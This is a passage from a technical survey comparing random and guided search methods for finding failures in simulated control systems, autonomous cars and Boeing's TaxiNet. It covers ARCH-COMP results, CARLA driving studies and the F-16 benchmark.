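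Part-X gives much stronger evidence that a statistical model of the score can help. In the fixed format, it violated AT1 in all ten searches, after 30.5 simulations on average, and the validator confirmed every violation. Random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations in the same format, so it needs at least 160 times as many simulations as Part-X. ConBO-LS succeeded in only five searches and needed 1,131.7 simulations, perhaps because it had to share its budget among all the transmission requirements. On AT6b, where failures are more common, Part-X needed 307.9 simulations and random sampling 472.2, but this difference could be due to chance.

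### ARIsTEO and OGAN

The model that ARIsTEO searches is a short formula, which it first fits to a single run of the real simulator. In the competition, for a system with one input u and one output y, the formula was of this type:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−2) + b₂u(t−3)

Here t counts time steps, and the fit determines only a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. ARIsTEO then uses S-TaLiRo's search algorithm to look for a violation in the formula's output.

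Such a formula is quick to fit and search, but because it is linear, it can describe a steady response to the throttle but not a gearbox that behaves differently in each gear. This may be why ARIsTEO did poorly on AT6b, where the car has to gain speed without revving the engine too high. But on the fuel-control requirement AFC29, in the fixed format, it needed 2.0 simulations on average, compared with 25.1 for random sampling.

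OGAN fits a neural network instead of a formula, and a second network, the generator, takes the place of the search. Peltomäki and Porres took the idea from generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce realistic images. In OGAN the networks cooperate instead:

1. Simulate a small random sample of inputs and record their scores, scaled so that 0 means a violation and 1 is the safest result.
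2. Train the first network, called the discriminator, to predict the score of an input.
3. Train the generator to turn random noise into inputs for which the discriminator predicts a score of 0.
4. Choose the next input. With a fixed probability, draw it at random. Otherwise, draw candidates from the generator and keep the one with the lowest predicted score.
5. Simulate that input, add the result to the data, and return to step 2 with two new, untrained networks.

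The random draws in step 4 are a safeguard, because nobody knows beforehand how hard a requirement is. A large opening sample could waste simulations on an easy requirement, while a small sample could leave the discriminator with too little to learn from.

In step 4, OGAN draws candidates until the best one's predicted score is below a threshold, which rises with every draw. After k candidates the threshold is 1 − αᵏ, where α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.95, a candidate with a predicted score of 0.2 becomes acceptable after five draws. If the generator produces only inputs that look safe, the threshold eventually rises enough for OGAN to accept one, and simulating it gives the discriminator new training data.

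If the generator proposes an input that the discriminator wrongly predicts will cause a failure, the simulation result corrects the discriminator where it was wrong, which a random input might not do. The process can still get stuck in a local minimum. Peltomäki and Porres tested OGAN on problems from the competition and judged it to be on a par with the best tools there.

### What changed in 2026

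FReaK didn't take part in 2026, which makes the random baseline look better. Khandait and colleagues list eight tools in that year's report. In the free format, only Part-X did better than random sampling on AT2 and on the standard magnet requirement. It needed 6.7 simulations on AT2 against 7.6 for random sampling, a difference that could easily be chance, and 15.2 against 38.6 on the magnet. These figures date from 2025 because the Ψ-TaLiRo team submitted no new results. No tool violated the steam condenser's requirement, which FReaK had violated in all ten searches the year before.

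The two new tools are CRLFal, which is based on reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro, which prompts a language model, GPT-5, for up to eight inputs at a time. GLLMPro gives the model the signal names, the requirement and the earlier scores, but not the system's recorded outputs. It discards duplicate and invalid inputs before simulating them, so they don't count toward the budget.

Both tools used the fixed format, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table adds Part-X and FReaK from 2025, since the benchmarks didn't change:

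| Requirement | Random | Part-X | CRLFal | GLLMPro | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 10; 30.5 | 10; 30.7 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 4.5 |
| AT51 | 10; 20.5 | 10; 13.3 | 10; 40.7 | 10; 36.4 | 10; 17.7 |
| AT54: fourth gear must hold | 10; 47.9 | 10; 85.0 | 10; 23.3 | 10; 161.0 | 10; 103.0 |
| AT6b | 10; 472.2 | 10; 307.9 | 10; 53.3 | 9; 316.7 | 10; 17.4 |
| CC5 | 10; 37.4 | 10; 29.9 | 10; 4.5 | 7; 250.9 | 10; 47.5 |

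FReaK lost much of its lead in the fixed format. On AT54 it needed 103.0 simulations, about twice as many as random sampling, compared with 2.4 in the free format. It kept a clear lead on AT6b. CRLFal also did well on AT6b and was the only tool in the table to clearly beat random sampling on CC5. Its team limited each search to 100 simulations, so its results didn't depend on a large budget.

Like LLM-Falsifier, the other language-model tool, GLLMPro did well on AT1 by going straight to full throttle. On CC5 it did much worse than random sampling. On AT6b it needed 316.7 simulations, while LLM-Falsifier, which unlike GLLMPro shows its model the system's outputs, needed 4.7 in the free format. This fits the prompt experiment of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, in which the recorded outputs helped a great deal on AT6b, but the two tools also differ in their language models and input formats.

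### Reading the figures

The means leave out failed searches, so ARIsTEO's 2025 result on the magnet looks close to that of random sampling, at 49.8 simulations against 38.6. If each of its six failed searches used the full 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO found one counterexample per 2,300 simulations. Peltomäki and Porres include failed searches by using survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. It treats a failed search as one that would have needed more than 1,500 simulations.

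Even when all ten searches succeed, the mean is imprecise. The number of simulations random sampling needs varies so much that a mean of 251.3 over ten searches is compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 150 to 520. If two tools vary as much as random sampling does, one mean has to be about 2.5 times the other before chance is an unlikely explanation. FReaK's lead on AT6b is well above that ratio, but most of the differences on CC5 in 2025 are below it. FReaK has a higher mean than random sampling on CC5 but a lower median, 10 simulations against 14, because a few long searches raised its mean. Success counts are also imprecise, since a tool that succeeds in all ten searches may have a true success rate as low as 69%.

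Results also change between years in ways that chance can't explain. ARIsTEO violated AT6c, another speed limit at low engine speed, in all ten searches in 2025 and in none in 2026. The two reports describe its settings in the same words, so the software version or an unreported setting must have differed, or one of the entries is wrong. A few figures are inconsistent with the competition's rules. In the fixed format, for example, FReaK's mean for CCx in 2025 is 1,723.6 simulations, above the limit of 1,500.

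The simulation counts leave out the work of tuning a tool, such as writing ATheNA's separate score for each requirement. FlexiFal's developers, whose tool fits a decision tree to the scores, chose the size of its initial sample by trial and error, looking for the smallest one that still led to a violation, and the results don't include those trials. In 2020, FalStar's adaptive search used signals with two to four segments, which its developers already knew was enough to violate every transmission requirement. An engineer with a new system would have to do such tuning without knowing where the failures are, or whether there are any.

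The comparison also ignores run time, so a tool can spend minutes choosing each input without lowering its ranking. The organizers do report that Part-X spent about 53% of its time on simulation for AT2 and 95% for CC4, so nearly half of its time on AT2 went into its own calculations. The wider competition has started to run tools in containers on common hardware (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*), but the system doesn't yet cover every category.

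### What carries over to scenes and cameras

Many of the benchmarks fail at extreme inputs. In 2020, the tool Breach began each search with up to 64 corner points, where every input value is at the minimum or maximum of its range, followed by Halton points. Ernst and colleagues say that a problem is probably trivial if Breach always solves it within the first 100 simulations. In the fixed format, Breach did so on 15 of 23 requirements, averaging no more than 30 simulations on each. They concluded that the competition clearly needed harder benchmarks. The synthetic models added in 2025 partly address this need, and no tool found a violation in the second of them in either year.

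Starting the search at the corners makes less sense for a perception network, which may fail only at moderate settings. The competition's neural networks read and control a few physical quantities, so their scores are smoother than those of a system that must recognize an object in an image. FReaK's advantage also depends on an input signal that steers the system throughout the run. Scenario parameters such as the time of day or the color of a parked car are usually fixed before the run starts, so a model of how the system responds to its inputs helps less.

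The random baseline is easier to apply elsewhere because it assumes nothing about the system. If a tool needs 200 simulations to find a failure in a driving scenario, that figure is hard to judge without results from random sampling on the same scenario. VerifAI did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026, and no entry in those years relied on Halton or cross-entropy sampling, so the results do not rank the samplers that VerifAI's users choose between.

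## Comparisons on simulated driving

In the most direct comparison of VerifAI's own samplers, Viswanadha and colleagues ran cross-entropy, bandit and Halton sampling on scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Cross-entropy sampling found the most counterexamples and Halton sampling the fewest. Bandit sampling found slightly fewer than cross-entropy sampling but spread its runs more widely. Other driving studies compare random search with genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning, and in one of them random search did just as well.

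### Seven pre-crash scenarios

Viswanadha and colleagues based their scenarios on a list of common situations before crashes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and selected seven for the comparison. Each search lasted 30 minutes, and each simulation covered at most about 30 seconds of driving. The center of the tested car had to stay at least 5 m from the centers of other vehicles. Halton and cross-entropy sampling ran once with a single simulator process and once with five. The table shows how many times as many simulations they completed with five:

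| Scenario | Increase in simulations |
|---|---|
| 1. Car goes straight at an intersection while an oncoming car turns left | 3.96 |
| 2. Car turns left while an oncoming car goes straight | 4.27 |
| 3. Car passes the one ahead and returns to its lane | 3.87 |
| 4. Another car passes the tested car | 4.27 |
| 5. Car tries to pass, but the one ahead speeds up | 2.73 |
| 6. Pedestrian crosses unexpectedly in front of the car | 3.26 |
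| 7. Pedestrian crosses unexpectedly in front of two cars | 5.04 |

Scenic can stop a simulation early when the scene meets certain conditions, so some searches consist of many short runs. This is probably why five processes ran slightly more than five times as many simulations in the last row.

The samplers, all run with five processes, rank as their designs would suggest. Viswanadha and colleagues plot the counts in a bar chart and give only the ranking in the text. They add that a similar share of runs failed with cross-entropy and with the bandit sampler, so the bandit sampler's extra exploration did little to lower that share.

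The comparison measures how many failures each sampler finds in half an hour. An engineer who needs only one failure would instead want to know how many simulations it takes to find the first. Cross-entropy and the bandit sampler should have little advantage in finding it, because neither adapts to the scores until a run fails. The study also leaves out simulated annealing, Bayesian optimization and uniform random sampling.

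It reports no repeated searches either, so small differences may be due to chance. Suppose two samplers make 100 runs each, and one finds 40 failures and the other 30. If both had the same true failure rate, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in seven.

Correct driving can also violate the requirement, because lanes are usually 3 to 4 m wide and two cars side by side in neighboring lanes have centers less than 5 m apart. Viswanadha and colleagues say that counterexamples roughly correspond to collisions or near-collisions, but in scenarios 3 and 4 an ordinary pass would count as a violation. A sampler could therefore score well in those scenarios by producing many completed passes.

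In the experiment with five other cars at an intersection, the bandit sampler succeeded, while cross-entropy had failed. Given a priority order for the five requirements, the bandit sampler found violations of four with one process and all five with five processes. Without an order, it found violations of three with one process and four with five. But cross-entropy received a single combined requirement, while the bandit sampler received a separate score for each car, so the difference in results could come from the feedback rather than the sampler.

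### The orange car behind the traffic cones

Active search also found the failure in which an orange car hides the traffic cones in front of it. Dreossi and colleagues simulated this scene in Webots, a robotics simulator. The tested car follows its lane with a conventional line detector, and a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate falls below 15 m, the car starts to change lanes. It must keep a minimum distance from the cones without overshooting the new lane.

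The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the color of the disabled car, and the tested car's cruising speed and reaction time. In the counterexample, the lane change began too late, and the tested car hit the disabled one.

Dreossi and colleagues credit active samplers guided by the robustness score with finding the failure, but they don't say which samplers, how many simulations the search took or how random sampling would have compared. Random sampling might also have found the failure quickly. If a tenth of the allowed colors were close enough to orange and always led to a crash, random sampling would need ten simulations on average to find one. The score could still have helped if the network recognized the cones a little later against reddish cars than against gray ones, because the lane change would then start later and the margin would shrink before the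 first crash.

In a second test, Dreossi and colleagues drew the starting positions at random. The test recreated a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit an autonomous car that was going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The researchers wanted to know how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the autonomous car for it to avoid the crash reliably. Random draws suit this question because the answer depends on the whole range of starting positions, including the safe ones.

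### From simulation to a test track

A failure in simulation is useful only if the real vehicle has the same weakness. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether this was true of a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. They built a detailed copy of a Californian test track in the LGSVL driving simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stopping partway before continuing.

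The scenario has three parameters: when the pedestrian starts (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long the hesitation lasts (1 to 3 seconds). VerifAI drew all three from the uniform distributions in the Scenic program, so the sampling was passive. In 2% of the 1,294 simulations, the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, the limit in the requirement.

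Most of the failures lay in one cluster, where the pedestrian walked only a short way before hesitating. The researchers chose seven settings for the track, where a motor pulled a jointed pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform, and ran each several times:

| Result in simulation | Settings | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
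| Passed, with only safe runs nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight track runs with failing settings (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 14 of the other 15 runs (93.3%) were safe. With only eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate is wide, from about 24% to 91%. The simulation was still clearly informative. If its results were unrelated to the track results, there would be a less than 1% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight.

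Apollo's recordings suggest three kinds of cause for the unsafe runs. In the collision, the software didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it kept switching between yielding and going ahead, or planned in a similarly unsafe way.

Random sampling was a sensible choice for this study. At a failure rate of 2%, it takes an average of 50 simulations to find a counterexample, and Fremont and colleagues also needed settings that passed clearly or narrowly. A search that concentrated on failures would have given them less information about where the safe settings were. Track testing took much more effort than simulation. Eight people spent half a day on setup and calibration and another half day on about 25 runs.

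The simulations also varied between runs with the same settings, because Apollo or its connection to the simulator didn't behave identically each time. This variation can mislead an active sampler. Simulated annealing may accept a worse point because one run happened to score low, and a Gaussian process that assumes exact scores will fit the noise as if it were part of the function being searched. A passive sampler chooses the same points regardless of the scores, although some settings may pass in one run and fail in the next.

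### Learned and evolutionary search against random search

*Dynasto* (2026) reports a clear advantage for guided search in tests on HighwayEnv, a simple simulator that shows traffic from above. A genetic algorithm searches for dangerous initial conditions, described by 11 parameters. It keeps a set of candidate settings, favors those with the best results, and combines and randomly changes them to make new ones. In a second search, a reinforcement-learning agent controls another vehicle during the run.

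On both driving systems in the study, the genetic algorithm found more failures than random search, with a large effect size. To isolate the effect of choosing initial conditions, a second comparison on the first system kept the reinforcement-learning agent but replaced the genetic algorithm with random sampling. This version found fewer failures, again with a large effect size, which is good evidence that guiding the search helped with those 11 parameters. But HighwayEnv doesn't test whether a network can recognize objects in camera images, so the score guiding the search may be smoother than in CARLA.

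A replication study shows that such a comparison can easily go wrong. Haq and colleagues (2023) reported that MORLOT, a tester based on reinforcement learning, found violations of more requirements than random search did. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in CARLA with the same driving system, TransFuser, a neural network that plans the car's path from camera and laser data.

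At each step of the drive, the tester can slightly adjust the speed or steering of the car ahead, the movement of a pedestrian, or the weather and light. TransFuser had to meet six requirements, such as staying in its lane, avoiding collisions and reaching its destination in time. Each method had four hours per search and made 20 searches on each of three routes.

The published code had a setting that determined how it detected collisions. In one mode it used the simulator's collision sensors, and in the other it relied on the distances between objects. These distances often stayed slightly above zero when cars had in fact collided. MORLOT's code corrected for this, but the random tester's didn't, so many of its collisions went uncounted in that mode. The table gives the average number of violations per search:

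| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random search matched MORLOT in how many of the six requirements it violated, with no statistically significant difference. With distances only, random search recorded no collisions with the car ahead. The published code used distances only by default, which probably explains MORLOT's earlier lead.

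For each requirement, MORLOT keeps a table that estimates the value of every action in every situation. A situation is described by 19 quantities, including positions, speeds and weather. With only two intervals per quantity, there would be 524,288 situations, and with 17 possible actions each table would have about 8.9 million entries. Four hours of driving can fill only a small part of such a table.

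Giamattei and colleagues then built an agent with a single objective and a neural network in place of the table, so that it could generalize between similar situations. It significantly outperformed random search. Reinforcement learning can therefore help in CARLA, but the benefit depends on whether the method can learn enough within the budget.

The starting scenarios also affect how many failures a search finds. In *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Tu, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested six driving systems, including Apollo and Autoware, with two fuzzing tools, which repeatedly change existing tests in search of failures. They ran each six-hour search ten times. When they replaced the starting scenarios with ones generated from text descriptions and traffic images, the tools found 33% to 124% more failures.

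The search algorithms stayed the same, so the gain came from the scenarios. One of the tools normally starts with a single other road user and sunny weather, while the new scenarios contain 7.8 road users on average. Tu and colleagues also found 37 failures by running the new scenarios without any search.

### Failure rate, cost per run and number of parameters

Active search is most useful when failures are rare, simulations are slow, and a failure requires an unfavorable combination of many parameters. The driving studies provide stronger evidence for the first two conditions than for the third.

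Failure rates can differ greatly between scenarios even for the same network. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses VerifAI's bandit sampler in CARLA to test LaneGCN, a network that predicts where nearby cars will go. A run counted as a failure when the prediction error exceeded a limit. The failure rate ranged from 2.5% to 51% across scenarios, and was highest when the tested car turned right while an oncoming car turned left across the intersection.

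If random draws failed as often as the bandit sampler's, random search would need an average of 40 simulations to find a failure in the first scenario and two in the second. Even a perfect sampler could save only one simulation in the second scenario. Random draws may fail less often, because the bandit sampler favors regions where it has already found failures.

Failures are even more common in ScenicRules, the 2026 driving benchmark. Chang and colleagues test two drivers, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning, on 227 scenarios in the MetaDrive simulator. They use only the bandit sampler, with 30 simulations per scenario at about 20 seconds each. Depending on the driver and the type of scenario, between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs break at least one of the benchmark's driving rules, so finding a first counterexample is trivial.

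A search could still help find severe violations. ScenicRules gives each run an error value between 0 and 1, with a broken rule weighted more heavily when more rules rank below it. For the rule-based driver in ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the average error was 0.127 and the worst was 0.979. Chang and colleagues don't compare the bandit sampler with random sampling, so their results don't show how much the search helped find the worst runs.

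Whether reducing the number of simulations is worth the effort depends on how long each one takes. Suppose a simulation takes a minute and an active sampler needs a tenth as many simulations as random search. At a failure rate of 2%, the sampler shortens the average search from 50 minutes to five. At 0.1%, it shortens the search from about 17 hours to less than two. Extra computers can provide part of this speedup with any sampler. Indaheng and colleagues ran their tests 1.5 times as fast with two simulator processes and 3.1 times as fast with five.

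The effect of the number of parameters is harder to isolate. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) tested a motion planner with increasing numbers of parameters and found groups of failures with one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than a full grid. But a grid is a weak baseline. A grid with ten values for each of four parameters has 10,000 points. If 1% of the space fails, random search needs 100 simulations on average to find a first failure, which is also two orders of magnitude fewer. A fifth parameter would make the grid ten times as large, but it would slow random search only if it made failures rarer. Random search would take longer to find every group of failures, but the comparison with a grid doesn't show how much longer.

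Searching over more parameters can also find failures that are absent from a smaller space. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) used VerifAI to look for ways a malicious driver could avoid being hit while making the cars behind crash into each other. Those cars used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car ahead. In earlier work, the attacker had to follow a fixed pattern, such as a wave of braking and acceleration with an adjustable frequency and strength. When the attacker could choose the throttle or brake freely over time, the search found dangerous maneuvers that the fixed patterns had missed.

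Random sampling was enough for three parameters in the track study, while a genetic algorithm did better with 11 in *Dynasto*. This fits the idea that guiding the search matters more as parameters are added, but the two studies also used different simulators, driving systems and requirements, so the number of parameters may not be the reason.

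## Comparisons on aircraft taxiing and collision avoidance

Random sampling was also enough to find failures in TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, because almost half of all simulated runs failed. Fremont and colleagues used Halton points to confirm the cause of one failure, and both Halton and cross-entropy sampling to produce training data for a better network. Random sampling seems insufficient for ARCH-COMP's F-16 benchmark, since some tools needed hundreds of simulations to make the aircraft crash and one never did. However, the competition has no result for random sampling on that benchmark.

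### Random runs on TaxiNet

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the system without describing its training images, so they didn't know in advance where it might be weak. After a first round of experiments, they learned how Boeing had trained the network, trained their own version and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published figures come from the second round.

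The tests ran in the flight simulator X-Plane. For each run, a Scenic program drew the starting conditions at random:

- a time between 6 am and 6 pm
- a position up to 8 m left or right of the centerline and up to 2,000 m along the runway
- a heading up to 30° away from the direction of the runway
- the weather, with no rain and any of six cloud types in two thirds of the runs, and 25% to 100% rain with a suitable cloud type in the rest

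At first the program also varied a tire mark on the runway, but the researchers removed the mark because it had almost no effect. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

Of more than 4,000 random runs, 55.2% met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. A random search therefore needs on average 2.2 simulations to find a violation and 11 to find a run that leaves the runway, so no active sampler could save much time. These rates apply to the chosen mix of conditions, which includes many starts far from the centerline, and not to ordinary taxiing.

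The researchers ran thousands of simulations to find out why the system failed, and plotted the score against each parameter in turn. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It did about equally well along most of the runway but veered off it when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. In the worst stretch, the median score was −32, so half of the runs strayed more than about 33 m from the centerline.

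To find out which component was at fault, they repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller could have handled all of these starts and the network had caused the failures.

### Halton points and the aircraft's shadow

The same plots showed that TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky. This was puzzling because the images were bright at that time, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, though clouds make it much fainter.

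They tested this explanation in a second scenario with no clouds and a fixed starting position. Only the time of day varied, and VerifAI's Halton sampler chose its values. With shadows on, the score fluctuated strongly in the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared. They had thus found the problem with random sampling and confirmed its cause with Halton sampling.

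Halton sampling suits this kind of test. In base 2, the first 63 points divide the 12 hours into equal steps of about 11 minutes. With 63 random times, the largest gap would average 53 minutes, long enough to hide one of the fluctuations. Halton sampling also gives the same times with and without shadows, so each pair of runs differs only in the shadow. An active sampler would probably have chosen different times in the two tests because the scores differed. For a single parameter, a grid would have worked just as well.

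The original network's failures also depended on combinations of parameters. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, while at 2 pm the opposite was true. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler treats each parameter separately, so it would have had trouble with this pattern, as with the slow and fast cars at the crossing.

### Cross-entropy sampling and the runway intersection

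Fremont and colleagues applied cross-entropy sampling only after they had retrained TaxiNet on new random images. Retraining had largely removed the dependence on time and clouds, but TaxiNet still had trouble at the intersection. The remaining failures depended mainly on one parameter, the distance along the runway, which suits a sampler that treats parameters separately.

After about 1,200 runs, the sampler had shifted most of its probability to the intersection:

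| Starting distance | Probability at first | Probability after about 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 m | 10% | 5% |
| 200–1,200 m | 50% | about 1%, together with the last row |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 10% | 16% |
| 1,400–1,600 m | 10% | 79% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | see second row |

These are the places where the retrained network did worst, but 1,200 random runs would have shown this too. They would put about 120 runs in each 200 m stretch, enough to estimate the failure rate there to within about 9 percentage points. The sampler adds an automatic source of further failures, because an engineer can draw new starting conditions from the learned distribution without first studying the plots and writing a new Scenic program.

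The learned distribution exaggerates the intersection's share of the failures. The retrained network failed in 18% of random runs, and only 10% of all random runs started between 1,400 and 1,600 m. Even if every run from that stretch had failed, the stretch would account for only 56% of the failures, but the sampler gave it 79%. Refitting without weights causes this, as it did with the slow and fast cars at the crossing. The sampler found the worst stretch, but a training set drawn from this distribution would contain too few of the other failures.

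### Which data made the better network

The researchers took one image from each sampled starting condition and used these images to train new versions of the network. The first three new networks in the table had training sets of the same size as the original. The last three started from the network trained on random images and received 20 more passes of training, with 20% more images added to its data:

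| Training data | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| New Halton images | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, weighted by hand | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random, plus more random images | 85% | not given |
| Random, plus images from the cross-entropy distribution | 82% | not given |
| Random, plus images of the intersection | 73% | not given |

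Most of the improvement came from replacing the original images with random ones that covered the whole range of conditions. Halton images barely changed how often the aircraft met the requirement. With about 4,000 runs per network, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

The drop in runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be due to chance in the test runs. It could still be due to chance in training, because networks trained on equally good data can differ and the study reports only one network for each kind of data. Halton sampling's more even coverage is also a plausible explanation, since random sampling leaves larger gaps in the training images. Training several networks on separate random and Halton sets would show whether the sampling method caused the drop.

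Adding images from the cross-entropy distribution did not improve that network beyond its initial 82%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 85%. Extra images of the intersection made the network worse. One possible reason is that each image shows only the start of a run. An aircraft that starts at 1,300 m may fail later, when it reaches the intersection, but its training image would show an ordinary stretch of runway.

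Concentrating on failures does not necessarily spoil a training set. The set weighted by hand drew half of its images from 1,200–1,600 m, 35% from the first 400 m, where the network also had difficulty, and the rest from elsewhere, so 25% of its images came from between 1,350 and 1,550 m. The set with extra intersection images has the same share from that stretch, because 10% of the original set was already there and the added images equal another 20% of the original set, giving 30/120. The network trained on the hand-weighted set reached 86%, while the one trained with extra intersection images reached 73%.

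The share of intersection images therefore can't explain the difference. The better network was trained from scratch, and its validation set, the images used to monitor training, came from the ordinary random scenario. The worse one was trained starting from an existing network, and its validation set also contained extra intersection images. Any of these differences, or chance, could matter. With the hand-weighted set, the aircraft now rarely left the runway near the intersection, though it still typically strayed several meters. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than with random or Halton images. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might help.

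### The F-16 benchmark

The F-16 benchmark, in which an autopilot must pull the jet up before it hits the ground, has 16 continuous variables and a set of rules for switching between maneuvers, but no neural network. The search chooses three starting angles:

| Angle | Range |
|---|---|
| Roll (how far the aircraft banks) | 36° to 51° |
| Pitch (negative means nose down) | −72° to −63° |
| Yaw (its direction) | −67.5° to −22.5° |

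The altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds, so the score is the lowest altitude in the run. Because nothing else varies during the run, the competition's two input formats are identical for this benchmark.

In the 2025 results of Khandait and colleagues, FReaK needed one simulation in each of its ten searches. ConBO-LS, the Bayesian optimization entry, succeeded in all ten of its searches with a mean of 123.0 simulations. Two other tools also succeeded in all ten, with means of 171.9 and 388.5, while Part-X failed in all ten. Their 2026 results do not include FReaK and list four entries with ten successes each and means from 45.9 to 388.5. The results for ConBO-LS and Part-X carry over from 2025.

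Nobody ran random sampling on this F-16 benchmark in 2025, so the zero that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show for it marks a missing value, not a finding that random search finds no failures. The validator also couldn't check the reported crashes.

Without a random-search baseline, the published figures for ConBO-LS don't show whether its Gaussian process saved few simulations or many. The median search took 125 simulations, so at least half of the searches found no crash in the initial sample of 100. If half of all random samples of 100 contain a crash, about 0.7% of the space fails, and a random search would need 145 simulations on average, hardly more than ConBO-LS. If only 0.1% of the space fails, a random search would need 1,000, and the Gaussian process would have cut that number by almost nine tenths.

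FReaK's reported figure of one simulation per search is even harder to interpret, because the tool normally runs a random simulation first to build its model. If that simulation ended in a crash in all ten searches, most of the search space would have to produce crashes, which doesn't fit the results for ConBO-LS. Perhaps FReaK's team didn't count the first simulation, in which case the model's first suggestion produced a crash every time. Or the tool may have begun from a fixed starting point that fails, in which case the model contributed nothing.

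Part-X gave a 95% confidence interval from zero to zero for the share of the F-16's parameter space that fails. If the crashes found by the other tools are real, an interval of exactly zero is wrong. The local models in Part-X can miss a small failure region, just as a single Gaussian process can, and this error carries over into the confidence interval.

### Crashes at the edge of the range

The language-model results suggest where the F-16 failures lie. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested three models on this benchmark, and had to enter the names of the angles by hand because the simulator is a Python program rather than a Simulink model:

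| Model and prompt | Successful searches | Mean simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, full prompt | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-nano, full prompt | 10 of 10 | 3.2 |
| gpt-5-nano, inputs and scores only | 10 of 10 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, full prompt | 9 of 10 | 12.4 |

The smaller OpenAI model did about as well when given only unnamed numbers and scores, so it can't have needed knowledge of aircraft. It probably tried values at the ends of the ranges. ATheNA's hand-written score supports this explanation, since it favors the largest roll and the steepest dive.

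If the failures are in the corners of the parameter space, an engineer could find one by simulating the corners. Suppose a crash requires the roll and the pitch each to be in the worst tenth of its range, whatever the yaw. Then 1% of the space fails, and a random search needs 100 simulations on average. Two of the space's eight corners fail, so trying the corners one by one takes at most seven simulations. A low count on the F-16 may therefore be due more to a method's tendency to sample extreme values than to its use of the score.

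On TaxiNet, a search with the same preference would find some failures and miss others. Failures are more likely when the aircraft starts far from the centerline, at a steep angle, or at dawn. But a search limited to the corners would not have tested the intersection, which lies at about 1,450 m on a range that ends at 2,000 m, or the shadow, which causes trouble in the middle of the afternoon.

### Comparing samplers on the same aircraft

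The TaxiNet and F-16 results aren't enough to show that active search becomes worthwhile when failures are rare, because the two systems differ in more than failure rate. They also differ in the number and type of parameters, whether they use a camera and a neural network, and where the failures lie. The TaxiNet results don't provide a ranking of the samplers either, because each had a different task. Random sampling tested the original network over all six parameters, Halton sampling varied only the time of day, and cross-entropy sampling tested a retrained network.

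TaxiNet shows that the usefulness of active search can change as a system is developed. To find a run in which the aircraft leaves the runway, random search needs an average of 11 simulations for the original network, 26 for the network trained on random images, and 200 for the one trained on hand-weighted images. At 30 seconds each, 200 simulations take 100 minutes if the simulator runs in real time. For that last network, a 95% chance of finding at least one departure requires 598 simulations, or about five hours.

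The last of these networks would make a good test for the samplers. Each sampler would search for a runway departure over the same six parameters, with the same budget and at least ten repetitions. The score would probably help, because the aircraft strays several meters from the centerline near the intersection even when it stays on the runway. A guided search would use these near misses to sample more often where departures are most likely, whereas random sampling would still start 80% of its runs outside the stretch from 1,200 to 1,600 m.

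## Many parameters, and discrete parameters mixed with continuous ones

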